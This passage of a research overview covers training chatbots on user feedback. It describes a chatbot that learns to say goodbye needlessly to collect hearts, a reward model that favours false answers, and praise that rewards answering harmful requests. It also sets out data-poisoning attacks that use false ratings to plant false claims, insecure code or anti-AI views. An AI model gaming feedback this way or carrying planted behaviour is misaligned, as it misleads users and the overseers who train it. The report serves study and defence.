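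The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three also used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Weight on the love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
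| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are so rare that even a million prompts give imprecise estimates of the gains. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger.

The increase in goodbyes shows that training on accurate labels can still produce unwanted behavior. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave love reactions the most weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on these reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

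The reward model also had two serious biases. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues kept those examples and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

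The experiment used one round of training on stored reactions. If the cycle were repeated, the next reactions would come from conversations with a chatbot that already says goodbye too often. Users might reward goodbyes less once they became annoying, or they might give them even more hearts, and the experiment can't show which.

### Complaints in the next message

Users rarely rate responses, so a company might prefer to learn from what they write after a response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

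In the hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the user messages after the first contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The language model GPT-4o-mini, when asked to check all of these messages, found only 36% of those with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A training program that relied on this model to detect feedback would start with many wrong labels.

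Praise could be misleading even when the program identified it correctly. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering harmful requests it should have refused. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore encourage the model to answer such requests.

The researchers then tested several ways of training on the feedback. One rewarded answers that received praise and penalised those that received complaints. Two others used only conversations with complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the model to copy. In one of these, GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the complaint. The table gives results for two small models trained on WildChat. MT-Bench contains short questions, and WildBench contains longer, harder ones. Higher scores are better.

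| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as rewards | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests also worked well, so much of the improvement in the last two rows probably came from copying a stronger model. The conversations came from older chatbots, and complaints about current assistants may be more informative.

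### Malicious ratings

Some users may give false feedback on purpose, as spammers do when they report their own messages as legitimate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could achieve with only an ordinary account. The attacker can't edit the training data or write the model's answers, but can get the model to produce a false statement or unsafe code and then rate that answer positively.

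The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The false claims were about invented entities. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. An attacker with direct access to the training data raised this to 97%, while one limited to prompts and ratings raised it to 51–65%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

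The difference was much larger when the model had to answer in its own words. With direct access, 93% of answers contained the false claim. With prompts and ratings alone, the model generally answered from what it already knew, even in tests with up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false claim.

Insecure code was an exception. After training with 10% poisoned examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily reinforce a behaviour the model already shows than instil a fact that contradicts what it learned earlier. This makes coding assistants a more plausible target than one would expect from the multiple-choice results alone.

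The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a multiple-choice test with false financial news, training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. This is probably because ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to correct a false claim about this one, as in the artificial problem with 10,000 features. A large service therefore can't assume that feedback from its many honest users will outweigh a few hundred false ratings on an obscure subject.

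The training method also matters. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred over the other, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but the attack appears much weaker under DPO in their results.

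A later test fits this pattern. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in one round of DPO to make models express negative views about AI without being asked. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves. This may be because DPO trains on the relative probability of the two answers. If the preferred answer's probability stays at 0.1% while the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 0.01%, the model has learned the preference without becoming any more likely to give the preferred answer.

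Both studies test a round of preference training on a prepared dataset, not a live stream. They don't show whether later honest feedback would remove the false claim, or whether repeated attacks would strengthen it. Commercial systems may also filter their feedback in ways the experiments did not reproduce.

### Defences in use and in development

The companies' main defences are tests before release, monitoring afterwards and separate rewards for qualities that users may not favour. These are better suited to general changes in behaviour than to one false claim on an obscure subject. Limiting how much of the training data a small group can supply, as Bursztein advises, would address such a claim more directly. Cursor's reports, OpenAI's accounts and Meta's study do not describe such a limit, although the companies may have unpublished ones.

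Cursor also uses feedback less directly, which should make it harder to exploit. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company sorts ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses the results to design tests and harder training tasks. Many of these tasks reward the model for code that passes automatic checks. A false rating might therefore lead Cursor to work on the wrong problem, but it would not directly reward a bad answer. The disadvantage is that the model adapts more slowly to its users.

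Researchers are also developing training methods that tolerate false preferences, such as the one proposed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Earlier work on noisy preferences mostly assumed random errors, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, so those earlier results may not hold against an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt.
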